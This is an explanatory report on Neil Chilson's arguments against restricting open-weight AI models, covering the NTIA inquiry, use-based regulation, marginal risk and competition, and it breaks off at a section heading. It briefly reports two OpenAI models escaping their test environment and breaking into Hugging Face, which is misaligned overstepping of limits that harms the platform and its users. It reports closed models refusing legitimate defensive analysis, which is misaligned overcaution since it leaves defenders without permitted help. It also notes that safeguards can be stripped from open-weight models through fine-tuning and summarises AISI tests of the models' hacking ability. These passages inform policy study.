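# Neil Chilson's views on open-source and open-weight AI models

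## Who Neil Chilson is and what the dispute over open weights is about

Neil Chilson is an American lawyer and computer scientist who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a US nonprofit that promotes a political and cultural climate friendly to emerging technologies. Since 2024 he has argued that governments should not restrict the publication of AI models that anyone can download. According to the Abundance Institute's *About Neil*, he has two degrees in computer science and one in law, and practised telecommunications law until January 2014. He then joined the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for competition and consumer protection, where he advised Maureen Ohlhausen, its acting chairman, and became chief technologist. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Neil Chilson* calls him "acting" chief technologist. He later worked at Stand Together, a philanthropic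 network, and at the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University. In 2021 he published *Getting Out of Control*, a book on leadership in complex systems, and his newsletter has the same name. He was still the Abundance Institute's head of AI policy on 30 June 2026, according to the witness list in the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Hearing on "American Global Competitiveness at 250"* (2026).

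### What it means to release a model's weights

A trained AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, and their final values determine how the model responds to what a user types. With a closed model, the developer keeps the file on its own machines and lets customers use the model through a chat page or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program call another). An open-weight model is one whose file the developer posts for anyone to download. "Open-source AI", in the strict sense, also requires the developer to release the code and enough information about the training data for an outsider to study and rebuild the model.

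Someone with the file can run the model on their own hardware, without an account or sending any data to the developer. They can also compress the model or fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples. An incident in July 2026 shows why that can matter. Two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*, from Brookings, reports that Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with Claude Opus and Claude Fable, two closed models from Anthropic. Both refused much of the work because their safeguards treated taking an exploit apart like launching one. Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in a version that the chipmaker Nvidia had compressed to run faster.

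Attackers have the same freedom that helped Hugging Face's defenders. *AI researchers and executives continue to underestimate the ...*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that fine-tuning can remove the safeguards from today's open-weight models relatively easily. A company that runs a closed model can watch for abuse and shut down accounts, but nobody can do that when a model runs on a stranger's server.

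A developer also cannot take back an open-weight release, because nobody can recall weights once someone has copied them to their own hardware, as Just Security pointed out in 2026 about Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The developer of a closed model can still shut it off. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two closed models from Anthropic. The company complied by switching both off for every customer, as Chilson and Thierer (2026) recount in *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*. If Anthropic had already published the weights, it could not have disabled other people's copies. Commerce withdrew the order at the end of the month, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

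### The NTIA inquiry and its outcome

In an executive order of 30 October 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to consult the public and report on the risks and benefits of "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) handled the job and published a request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in February 2024.

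The order concerned only downloadable models that met its definition of a dual-use foundation model. Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights), works across many contexts, and performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. NTIA began by asking how to define "open" and "widely available", including whether a model counts as widely available once 10,000 organisations hold it, once a million do, or only after open publication. It also asked how the risks of public weights compare with those of private weights and of other software and information. This comparison is central to what specialists call marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people could already do.

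The NTIA received 332 written comments (NTIA, 2024). Chilson and Logan Whitehair wrote one of them, the *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)*, dated 27 March 2024 (Chilson and Whitehair, 2024). They wrote in their own names and noted that their views were not necessarily the institute's.

NTIA published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), on 30 July. According to NTIA's fact sheet (2024), the report advised the government to watch for risks but not to restrict the weights of models then available. NTIA's press release (2024) advised against "immediately restricting" open weights, and the agency's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* kept the option of restricting certain classes of weights later. Until then, officials should gather evidence, evaluate it and act on what they found.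 Akin's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) describes the method as a marginal risk analysis, which assesses the particular dangers of open weights rather than those of AI in general. NTIA acknowledged that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", as quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024).

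In 2024, NTIA declined to restrict open weights, which was roughly the result Chilson wanted, but it did so because there was too little evidence. He and Whitehair had instead asked it to abandon the idea that open models need their own rules.

The dispute resurfaced in July 2026 over Chinese models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and released its weights on the 27th. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) cites independent measures that put the model within one generation of the American frontier. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models because of concerns about cyberattacks and the American lead in AI (Fortune, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026). It had enacted no blanket ban by 28 July (TechRepublic, *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls*, 2026).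 An industry letter of 24 July, published by Microsoft (2026), called for a strong open ecosystem in the United States. Anthropic also opposed a ban on open weights as a category, but it wanted mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what, if anything, developers should have to do before they irreversibly release a model's weights, and not only about whether to ban open models.

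### Where Chilson has stated his views

The NTIA comment remains the fullest account of his position. A year later, on 14 March 2025, Chilson and Josh T. Smith, who led the institute's work on energy, submitted *Comment on Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence* (2025) to the new Trump administration. They asked it to regulate uses of AI and warned that liability for model developers would hit smaller and open-source developers hardest. On 2 April 2025 Chilson testified before a House antitrust subcommittee. His written statement, *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape* (2025), repeated much of the NTIA comment's passage on competition word for word.

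Two essays on his newsletter followed in 2026. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, published before mid-June and written in the first person plural, argues against requiring government approval of models before release, partly on the ground that open-source developers could not survive the delays. The second, of 14 June, is the piece about Anthropic's models that Chilson wrote with Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank. It deals with closed models, but one request in it seems at odds with the 2024 comment. Chilson and Thierer want Congress to pass a "balanced statutory framework for frontier model safety", whereas Chilson and Whitehair had wanted model-level rules to cover only the direct risks of developing a model, not any risks from its use. Chilson and Thierer do not specify what the framework would contain, so it is hard to tell how much Chilson's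 position has changed.

The latest of these texts dates from 30 June 2026, when Chilson testified to a House Commerce subcommittee on a group of bills that included a draft Open-Source AI Leadership Act. In his written statement, Chilson (2026) again cited the NTIA comment, alongside recent reporting on Chinese open-weight models. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *CMT Subcommittee Holds Legislative Hearing on American Economic Competitiveness, Supply Chains* (2026) includes an exchange in which Representative Gabe Evans asked him how China had got ahead in open-source AI. Chilson answered that it was partly because "they had no alternative", since Chinese companies could not keep up with American frontier models. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 sixteen days after the hearing.

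### Openness as a gradient

Chilson and Whitehair read NTIA's questions as a first step toward regulation in which officials would divide models into open and closed, assign each group a level of risk, and impose legal burdens to match. They first object that models don't fall into two groups. Following the AI policy researcher Irene Solaiman, they describe openness as a gradient.

Some developers publish the software code behind a model, and Chilson and Whitehair cite Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral, as an example. Others publish the weights, as Meta did with Llama 2. Many keep the weights private but offer access through a chat page or an API, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Some companies build models only for internal use. Chilson and Whitehair think every approach except the last brings some of the benefits of openness. ChatGPT, for instance, made a powerful model available to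 millions of people who lacked the time or skill to set one up.

Licence terms also vary among models with public weights. Meta's licence for Llama 2 came with a policy that prohibited certain uses, such as spam. Mistral chose Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with no specific limits on use. Developers also differ in what they disclose about training data and fine-tuning, and in how much documentation they provide. Chilson and Whitehair expect dozens if not hundreds of such variations, and conclude that a regulatory line between "open" and "closed" would be "arbitrary in most cases".

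NTIA's request for comment had already described gradients from fully closed to fully open, and cited the same paper by Solaiman. The two sides agree that openness is a matter of degree but disagree about what a government may do with that fact. Chilson and Whitehair accept "open" and "closed" as convenient descriptions that may be useful to customers and academics, but say the labels should not trigger different legal duties. They think no principled line would last as the technology changes, and that regulators don't need one because the risk lies mainly in what people use a model for.

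They do think openness matters legally in one way. It may limit what the government can do, because they regard publishing weights as speech protected by the First Amendment. But they don't think a developer who publishes a model should have more obligations than one who keeps it private.

### Is the line arbitrary, or only unnecessary?

Chilson and Whitehair offer their own descriptive definition, which counts a model as open if its developer has publicly posted the weights in at least one freely accessible repository. This works fairly well. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B count as open, while GPT-4 and a company's internal models count as closed. Meta's ban on spam doesn't affect the classification, and neither does a developer's silence about training data. Those features vary by degree, but NTIA had been told to study a separate one, whether the public can get the weights.

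The download matters regardless of labels because it makes a release irreversible and lets a stranger remove the safeguards. ChatGPT's millions of users could get answers from a model without having the model itself. Chilson and Whitehair put chat access and published weights on one scale, which confuses how many people can use a system with who controls it. The fact that openness varies by degree is also a weak objection to a legal line, since the law sets a voting age even though people mature gradually.

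The charge that the definition is arbitrary has some force in borderline cases. If a developer licensed its weights to several hundred companies under contract, any number NTIA picked as the threshold for "widely available" would be something of a guess. It is unclear whether weights behind a registration form are still "freely accessible", and a company could add a form to avoid a duty on open models. Leaked weights fall outside the definition because the developer did not post them, although they are just as hard to recall. A careful statute would need to address each of these cases, but they are marginal, and the category's central cases are clear.

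The category in Biden's order was also narrower than the spectrum in the comment, covering only large models that had dangerous abilities or could easily gain them. Mistral 7B, with about seven billion parameters, was too small to qualify.

In his April 2025 testimony, Chilson noted that "open source" can mean many things in AI and said he meant foundation models with publicly available weights. Congress may soon have to define the term too. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act passed its subcommittee on 1 September 2026 (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). It would have the Commerce Department support the adoption of American open models, which officials can hardly do without deciding which models are open.

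In their summary, Chilson and Whitehair put the claim more mildly, calling the distinction "somewhat arbitrary and fortunately not necessary". Their argument depends mostly on the distinction being unnecessary. If all the danger lies in how people use a model, even a perfectly sharp line between open and closed wouldn't help a regulator. But if a release that can't be undone adds a separate danger, a rough line could be well worth drawing. The existence of a gradient between open and closed doesn't show which of these is true.

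## Why he would regulate uses of AI and not the release of models

Chilson and Whitehair argue that the danger lies in how people use a model. Their argument starts with the market process, which they describe as the basic way to manage the risks of any technology, because companies that want to keep their customers have to look after quality and reputation. To improve on the market, they argue, a government must know enough to be confident that intervening will serve its purpose better than doing nothing. They call this a "knowledge problem", a term from Friedrich Hayek's economic tradition, and they think it is especially bad for officials dealing with foundation models.

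### The knowledge problem

Chilson and Whitehair argue that all the risks NTIA had named, including threats to security and civil rights, would result from somebody using a model, as would the benefits. A foundation model is a general-purpose tool, and nobody could list everything people might do with it. An official who examines only the model therefore learns little about the harm it will cause, but can find out what went wrong and which remedy might work by examining a particular use. They conclude that regulation should apply to uses, and that rules for models would be "indirect at best" and at worst counterproductive.

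The premise that harm comes only from use is true of nearly any dangerous object. Explosives hurt nobody until someone sets them off, but governments still control who can buy them. Such controls are worthwhile if they prevent enough harm to justify the burdens they impose.

The point about listing uses is stronger, but it also isn't enough to prove Chilson and Whitehair's case. A regulator worried about a few kinds of disaster doesn't need a complete list of uses. Before any customer uses a model, a laboratory can give it a series of hacking tasks and count how many it completes, though it can't learn how many people would use those skills to attack and how many to defend, or what the public would lose if the developer held the model back. The knowledge problem is therefore a serious objection to confident predictions about the net effect of a release, but a weak one to testing for specific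 abilities.

Officials may also know less about how people are using AI than the argument requires. No company can monitor a downloaded model, so officials may learn of misuse only after it has caused harm.

### Power stations and lenders

Chilson and Whitehair compare AI to electricity, another general-purpose technology. People can hurt themselves and others with electricity, and the law responds with lawsuits, licences for electricians, consumer protection, product recalls and industry standards. Which rules apply depends on whether someone is wiring a house or charging a car. Governments also regulate power stations and transmission lines, often heavily, but they do so because of the particular risks and economics of generating and moving power. Nobody expects power station operators to prevent house fires caused by bad home repairs, or to stop a television transmitter from broadcasting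 lies.

This is why Chilson and Whitehair would limit model-level rules to the direct risks of development. They expected those risks to be small, since training a model is physically much safer than generating electricity. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face complicates this view because OpenAI was still testing the models that did it, so the harm came from development and not from a customer's misuse. Under Chilson and Whitehair's principle, a government could regulate that kind of risk at the model level.

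The electricity analogy works well for companies that build products on a model. If a firm sells a dangerous medical chatbot, a regulator can order it to withdraw the product, just as it can recall a faulty heater without restricting the power supply. The analogy works less well for model weights. A power company is more like the developer of a closed model, because it delivers current continuously and can cut a customer off. Publishing weights is closer to giving away a generator that anyone can copy for free.

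Several of the listed electrical safeguards apply before anyone gets hurt. Electricians need a licence before they wire a house, and manufacturers follow standards before they sell an appliance. The example therefore supports rules that vary with the use, but it doesn't show that those rules should mostly apply only after harm occurs.

Chilson and Whitehair's other main example is a lender that uses a foundation model to discriminate against racial minorities. This is already illegal, whatever software the lender uses and whether or not the model's weights are public. They use the example to show that existing law often covers harms done with AI, which is the second of three advantages they claim for use-based rules. The first is that officials who look at uses have better information, so they can target harm with fewer side effects. The third, which they consider the most important for NTIA's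 purposes, is that use-based rules treat open and closed models alike. Such rules would punish the person who misused a model and leave everyone else free to use it, on the principle that people should answer only for their own acts.

Laws on how AI is used are easier to enforce against some users than others. A lender is an easy case because it has an address, a licence and money to pay damages, and its victims can often be compensated. If an anonymous group abroad uses a downloaded model to shut down a hospital's computers, that is illegal too, but the police may never find out who did it. If the model were closed, the developer's account records might help them, and the developer could at least cut the group off.

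### Waiting for harm

Chilson and Whitehair prefer ex post enforcement partly because AI changes quickly and nobody can gather information about events that haven't happened yet. The harms that law deals with, such as physical injury, fraud and unjust discrimination, change slowly and will still be recognisable whatever the next model can do. A court or agency that examines one case at a time can also learn the facts of that case and adapt. The FTC, Chilson's former employer, polices deceptive business practices in a similar way.

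But laws that apply only after harm is done deter people only if they expect to be caught and have something to lose. Such laws also depend on a remedy being possible, and no defendant could pay for the damage from a pandemic. A court can order one offender to stop using a model, but it can't take the file away from everyone else who has a copy. Chilson and Whitehair don't address these cases in the comment. They could reply that criminals also use laptops and encryption, which governments don't restrict for that reason, and that an American rule wouldn't bind foreign developers. The first reply depends on how much more a model helps an attacker than a laptop does.

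In January 2026, Chilson reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. In the review, published in Reason as *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, he objects that the book's definition of intelligence conflates predicting the world with steering it, and that language models only predict. He adds that markets and societies would constrain even a superintelligent machine. These arguments mostly concern AI that pursues its own goals. They don't answer the worry that someone could deliberately use a capable model to harm others, and Chilson lists cybersecurity and misuse among the "real risks" that call for thoughtful governance.

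Some lawyers want the law to act after harm occurs, but against developers. In an interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan 2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes using tort law, the law of civil wrongs, to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite, where the law can make someone pay for damage even if they took reasonable care. Chilson rejects this kind of liability. His position therefore combines the view that law should mostly act after harm with a view about whom it should act against, and a reader could accept either without the other.

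Chilson and Whitehair also give a constitutional reason to leave releases alone, which would matter even if ex post enforcement had gaps. In the 1990s the US government treated encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. A federal district court held in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State* (1996) that the First Amendment protects source code, and Chilson and Whitehair argue that model weights deserve the same protection because they communicate information to a computer. The precedent is less secure than they suggest. An appeals court later agreed that encryption software was protected but withdrew its opinion when it granted a rehearing, as noted in a civil-society letter to the Commerce Department, the Open Source Initiative's *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). The signatories say only that restrictions on weights "may"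 be unconstitutional.

### How much of the security case is his own

In the comment, Chilson and Whitehair also make the more ambitious claim that openness can make AI safer. They offer little argument of their own for this and rely mainly on the record of open-source software. They say decades of experience with such software contradict the belief that open models are inherently riskier, and they cite a survey that found open-source components in every code base it examined in fields such as aerospace and transport, where reliability is crucial.

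That shows that careful companies trust open-source software, but it is only indirect evidence that openness made the software secure. The comparison with models is also weak because programmers can read source code, find a flaw and publish a repair, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way. James Landay of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI says in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* that people who download a model still can't see what it was trained on "or why it behaves the way it does".

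Developers can still improve a model by training it further and publishing a new version. A company with a vulnerable web server wants the repair because it is the one at risk, but someone who uses a model to attack others has no reason to install a safer version. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* reports that people can remove the safeguards from some open models in minutes.

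Chilson and Whitehair base the rest of their security case largely on the civil-society letter, which the Abundance Institute did not sign. They "fully agree" with its list of benefits, including safety and security. The letter's signatories argue that open models let independent researchers study risks and share what they learn, which helps regulators test AI systems. But they concede that openness may make some risks worse, and they ask the government to help develop better standards for testing and releasing open models. Chilson and Whitehair cite the benefits without mentioning the concession or the request.

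They add one safety argument of their own, predicting that open models may push companies to compete on safety and responsible use. Chilson left this out when he repeated the rest of the list in his April 2025 testimony, but that hearing was about competition.

In a letter opposing a California bill on frontier models, Chilson and nine others told state legislators that open-source AI has "an essential role in interpretability and safety research" (International Center for Law & Economics, 2024). Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. The signatories give no example, but the claim is sound. Researchers can examine a model much more thoroughly if they have its weights, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses open weights in some of its own safety research. But this doesn't show that researchers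 need public access to the most capable models. They can do some of this work on older open models, and a developer could give selected outsiders private access to newer ones, though those outsiders would then depend on its permission.

The security argument has gained supporters since 2024. Brookings maintains that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. The signatories of the industry letter that Microsoft published in July 2026 say openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety. They point out that attackers can breach closed models too, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure. Hugging Face's use of an open model to investigate its break-in is a good example of the defensive value they have in mind, though one example can't settle whether attackers or defenders gain more overall.

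### Marginal risk and the four-to-seven-month gap

Both sides say they want to measure marginal risk, the danger that a release adds. In the civil-society letter's example of disinformation, officials should ask how easily a propagandist could make fake images with a closed image generator or Photoshop before blaming open models for them. If it would be almost as easy, restricting open models would achieve little. Chilson and Whitehair never use the term, but their argument depends on the idea, since the government would have no reason to restrict a release that added no danger.

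The result depends heavily on what the open model is compared with. It adds a version without reliable safeguards if the alternative is a closed model of equal ability, but it may add very little if an open model nearly as good is already available. Each release in a series could add very little to what is already available, while the series as a whole gives attackers far more than they had at the start.

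AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates how long the first kind of difference lasts in hacking. AISI researchers tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for the earlier closed models that performed about equally well. They found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

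The researchers used two kinds of test. The first had 70 separate tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, ranging in difficulty from technically skilled beginner to expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, roughly matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

The second kind of test measured whether a model could carry out a long attack by itself. In one simulation, a model had to complete 32 steps to take over a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse. These results also cast some doubt on Chilson's claim in Reason that language models have "no ability to act in the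 world", because models connected to ordinary software tools can carry out many steps of an attack unaided.

The open models also cost less to run. A full-length run of the simulation cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. The open models' safeguards hardly hindered the testers.

AISI treats the network simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The simulations also lacked active defenders, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company. The estimate covers only hacking and predates any test of Kimi K3. It also doesn't show whether open models will soon match the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar lag of about four months for general ability.

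The short gap between closed and open models supports arguments on both sides. Supporters of open weights can say that restricting American developers would gain little time, because the leading open models come from China. Critics can say that whatever a closed model can do today, someone will be able to do with an open model, without safeguards, within months. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. A gap of months is awkward for ex post law, because a court case can easily last longer.

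### Anthropic's alternative

Anthropic has proposed a different test. On 27 July 2026 the company published a statement under the byline of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. Some observers had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open models to protect its business. The company denies ever advocating one and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, and he considers it irrelevant to that danger whether anyone publishes the weights. To counter it, he wants tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones.

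He also worries about cyberattacks and biological attacks, where he thinks open models may pose a higher risk. But he sees no point in barring American businesses from using open models, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for both open and closed models, with an exemption for less capable ones.

Despite their public quarrel, Amodei and Chilson both oppose banning open weights as a category, and neither thinks openness alone should trigger a legal duty. Other kinds of rules could therefore also treat open and closed models equally, which Chilson and Whitehair consider the most important advantage of use-based rules. Amodei and Chilson disagree about when the law should intervene and on what basis. Chilson and Whitehair would wait for a harmful use, because they doubt that officials can foresee much from the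 model alone. Amodei thinks rigorous tests can reveal the dangers in advance, and that waiting would be disastrous for some of them. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while building defences would take years.

According to the July industry letter, wide access favours defenders. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to favour attackers, and would use testing to settle the question. Tests can show what a model can do, but they are less good at showing who will benefit most from it, so that part of the knowledge problem remains.

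Chilson accepts that the testing he proposes would have to be global to work, which would require China's cooperation. He doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails. A closed model's developer could add monitoring and try again, but an open model's developer can't rely on safeguards that users can remove. If the weights of a failed model must stay private, the test becomes a form of government approval for powerful open models, which Chilson opposes.

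Other proposals also focus on decisions made before release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiers of openness based on risk assessment and demonstrated safety, and reports that developers have no common standard for deciding when to publish weights. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) thinks a ban would be a mistake. He wants the United States to fund capable open models that meet safety criteria, and to develop ways of removing dangerous abilities before release and safeguards that users can't easily remove.

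If such methods work, they could preserve much of what Chilson values in open models. But only the developer can apply them before the weights are released. Under a law that punishes misuse afterwards, the developer has little reason to apply them unless customers demand it or the government pays.

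## How he thinks open models spread innovation and competition

Chilson's economic case for open models begins with ordinary open-source software. He and Whitehair wanted NTIA to start by assuming that published weights do more good than harm, because they think open-source code has already done so.

### The software record

Their main evidence is a 2024 survey in which the software company Synopsys reviewed 1,607 code bases in 17 industries. Open-source code appeared in 96% of them and made up 77% of all the lines reviewed. They also cite a Harvard Business School working paper in which Manuel Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that open-source software is worth more than $8 trillion and that firms would need to spend 3.5 times more on software without it.

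These figures show that almost every business relies on code it didn't write or pay for, and that companies can still build profitable products on it. But Chilson and Whitehair also say the advantages of open source "overwhelmingly outweigh the disadvantages", which the figures can't show because they measure only use and value. A code base counts towards the 96% even if one of its free components has a dangerous flaw.

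We also can't learn from the record of open-source software who would pay for open models. A programmer can improve an open-source project in an afternoon, and thousands of small contributions add up, but somebody has to pay for an enormous training run before there is a large model to share. Outsiders also get less from open-weight models than from open-source code. When Mozilla examined sixteen notable open-weight releases in August 2026, none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A company can adapt such a model but can't rebuild it, so it depends on the developer for the next generation.

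Chilson and Whitehair accept that releasing weights is a different kind of openness from releasing source code. They think it offers many of the same benefits and also saves the recipient from paying for training.

### How free weights change who competes

In his April 2025 testimony, Chilson said that a foundation model is expensive to train, but that the developer can then use it for many purposes and each extra user adds little to the cost. This favours large companies, because a newcomer must pay the full cost of training before it earns anything. If the developer publishes the weights, newcomers can avoid that cost.

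If every good model is closed, a small firm that wants to sell a contract-review tool must either rent access on terms the developer can change or raise the money to train its own model. With an open model, it can download the weights and pay only for computers and the work of fine-tuning on legal documents. Its rivals can do the same, so they compete on the quality of their fine-tuning, their private data and the product itself. Hosting companies can all offer the original model too, which pushes its price down towards the cost of running it. Chilson and Whitehair call this "commoditization" and expect profits to move from the model to computing power, proprietary data, customisation and applications.

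They quote a leaked memo in which a Google employee complained that open-source developers were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. The gap is so large partly because the $100 didn't include the cost of training the original model, which someone else had already paid.

In 2024, the Abundance Institute was building AI tools on an open model, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B. Chilson and Whitehair say the model's low cost let the institute run far more experiments per donated dollar. They also didn't want the institute to rely too heavily on a single company's service, because it takes positions on AI policy that may conflict with those of AI companies. One nonprofit's experience is weak evidence about the whole market, but the concern about reliance would apply equally to a newspaper that investigates AI companies or a start-up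 that competes with them.

Kimi K3 was a later and larger example. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions within days of announcing the model because it had run out of computing capacity. Once Moonshot published the weights, other companies could serve the model on their own machines, whereas a closed developer's customers would have had to wait.

### The six benefits

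Chilson and Whitehair list six benefits for competition and innovation. The contract-review example illustrates three: lower barriers to entry, a shift in competition towards applications and fine-tuning, and the commoditisation of the models. They also expect new kinds of business, such as managing open models for customers or selling proprietary add-ons. The other two benefits are shared standards, since products built on a common technology should be easier to connect, and competition over quality and safety.

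Chilson and Whitehair offer little evidence for most of the list. For the claim about barriers to entry, they cite research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that generative AI tools help lower-performing workers most. But that research compares workers rather than companies, and a worker can get the same help from a closed model. Chilson and Whitehair mostly say that open models "could" or "may" have the other effects, yet they conclude that open models "do and will increase competition at the model layer".

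Some of these predictions have held up well. Companies such as Together AI and Fireworks AI now host open models for paying customers. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz. He sees open models as the way start-ups compete with much larger companies.

Chilson also included all six benefits in a 2024 comment to the Justice Department after its workshop on competition in AI. His April 2025 testimony includes five of them, omitting quality and safety.

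### His evidence that the industry is competitive

Chilson told the House antitrust subcommittee that AI was already "vibrant and competitive" and that overregulation was the main threat to it. He said 11 developers around the world had reached the level of GPT-4 in 2024. His source was an Epoch AI page on models "trained at the scale of GPT-4", which refers to the computing power used to train a model rather than how well it performs. Several organisations could therefore afford a very large training run. This supports his claim that the industry is competitive, but it also suggests that the cost of training was a smaller barrier than the case for open weights implies.

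He also pointed to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable models had "rocked the ecosystem" that January. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) dismiss that episode in *Are Open Models Catching Up*, writing that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 model for "any economically valuable work". This is probably an exaggeration, and a model can put pressure on rivals before many customers adopt it. But Cloutier and colleagues think the open models of summer 2026 are different, because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. Chilson's argument therefore has better evidence now than when he made it.

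His optimism about the rest of the industry is harder to reconcile with commoditisation. If profits move from models to computing power, they may go to Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips. Chilson attributes Nvidia's position to innovation and notes that AMD, Google, Amazon and Chinese companies are spending billions to challenge it. They may succeed, but until they do, open models could shift some market power from model developers to Nvidia.

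Chilson argues that restrictions on open-weight models "can be expected to harm competition". He cites the economist George Stigler's 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, which argued that established companies often use political influence to obtain rules that keep competitors out. Chilson adds that compliance costs weigh most on small firms. Stigler gives good reason to ask who benefits from a proposed rule, but he doesn't show that every safety rule protects incumbents. Whether one does depends on what it requires and whom it covers.

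In *Public Interest Comment on Topics from the Department of Justice*, Chilson draws on the economist David Teece, who thinks innovation drives competition at least as much as competition drives innovation. Chilson's example is the threat ChatGPT posed to Google's search engine. Google sells ads alongside a list of links, and a chatbot that gives a single answer leaves no obvious place for ads. A regulator who looked only at shares of the search market would have missed this threat. Chilson wants competition agencies to pay more attention to potential rivals and to what companies can build, and less to current market shares and short-term prices. He also asks the FTC to advise state legislatures on how to regulate AI without impeding open-source development.

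### How close open models are in 2026

Free models can turn AI into a commodity only if they are good enough to replace the ones people pay for. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one index of ability, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's *Open-weight models* page gave an estimate of around three months in October 2025, so open models had kept pace with the frontier but had not gained on it.

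Kimi K3 came out after the May estimate. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimates the new gap at perhaps three to five months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks it is at least four months and more likely six, partly because K3 probably does better on benchmarks than in practical use. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, somewhat supports this doubt. It found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

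For much commercial work, a lag of several months doesn't matter. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) points out that businesses can use a cheap model to summarise documents or answer customers and save the expensive one for hard problems. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models, had open weights. That month DeepSeek overtook Google, which had received the most requests for 51 weeks. These figures leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they probably overstate the market share of open models.

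Mozilla's survey of developers gives a more mixed picture. In it, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both, but open models made it into finished products or services 12 percentage points less often. The most common complaint, from 27% of those asked about their difficulties, was the cost of infrastructure or computing. Free weights save a company the cost of training a model but not the cost of running it. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs far more hardware than most small firms own, so many will have to rent it from a hosting company. They can at least change hosts without changing models, which a closed model's customers usually can't do.

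Prices for AI models have fallen, as Chilson and Whitehair would expect. According to Mozilla, the cheapest model of roughly GPT-4's ability cost about a sixtieth as much in 2026 as it did 45 months earlier. Better chips, more efficient models and competition among closed developers must also have contributed, so it is hard to say how much of the fall is due to open weights. The fall may not continue, since DeepSeek raised its output prices on 16 August to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level.

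### Chinese models and the July dispute

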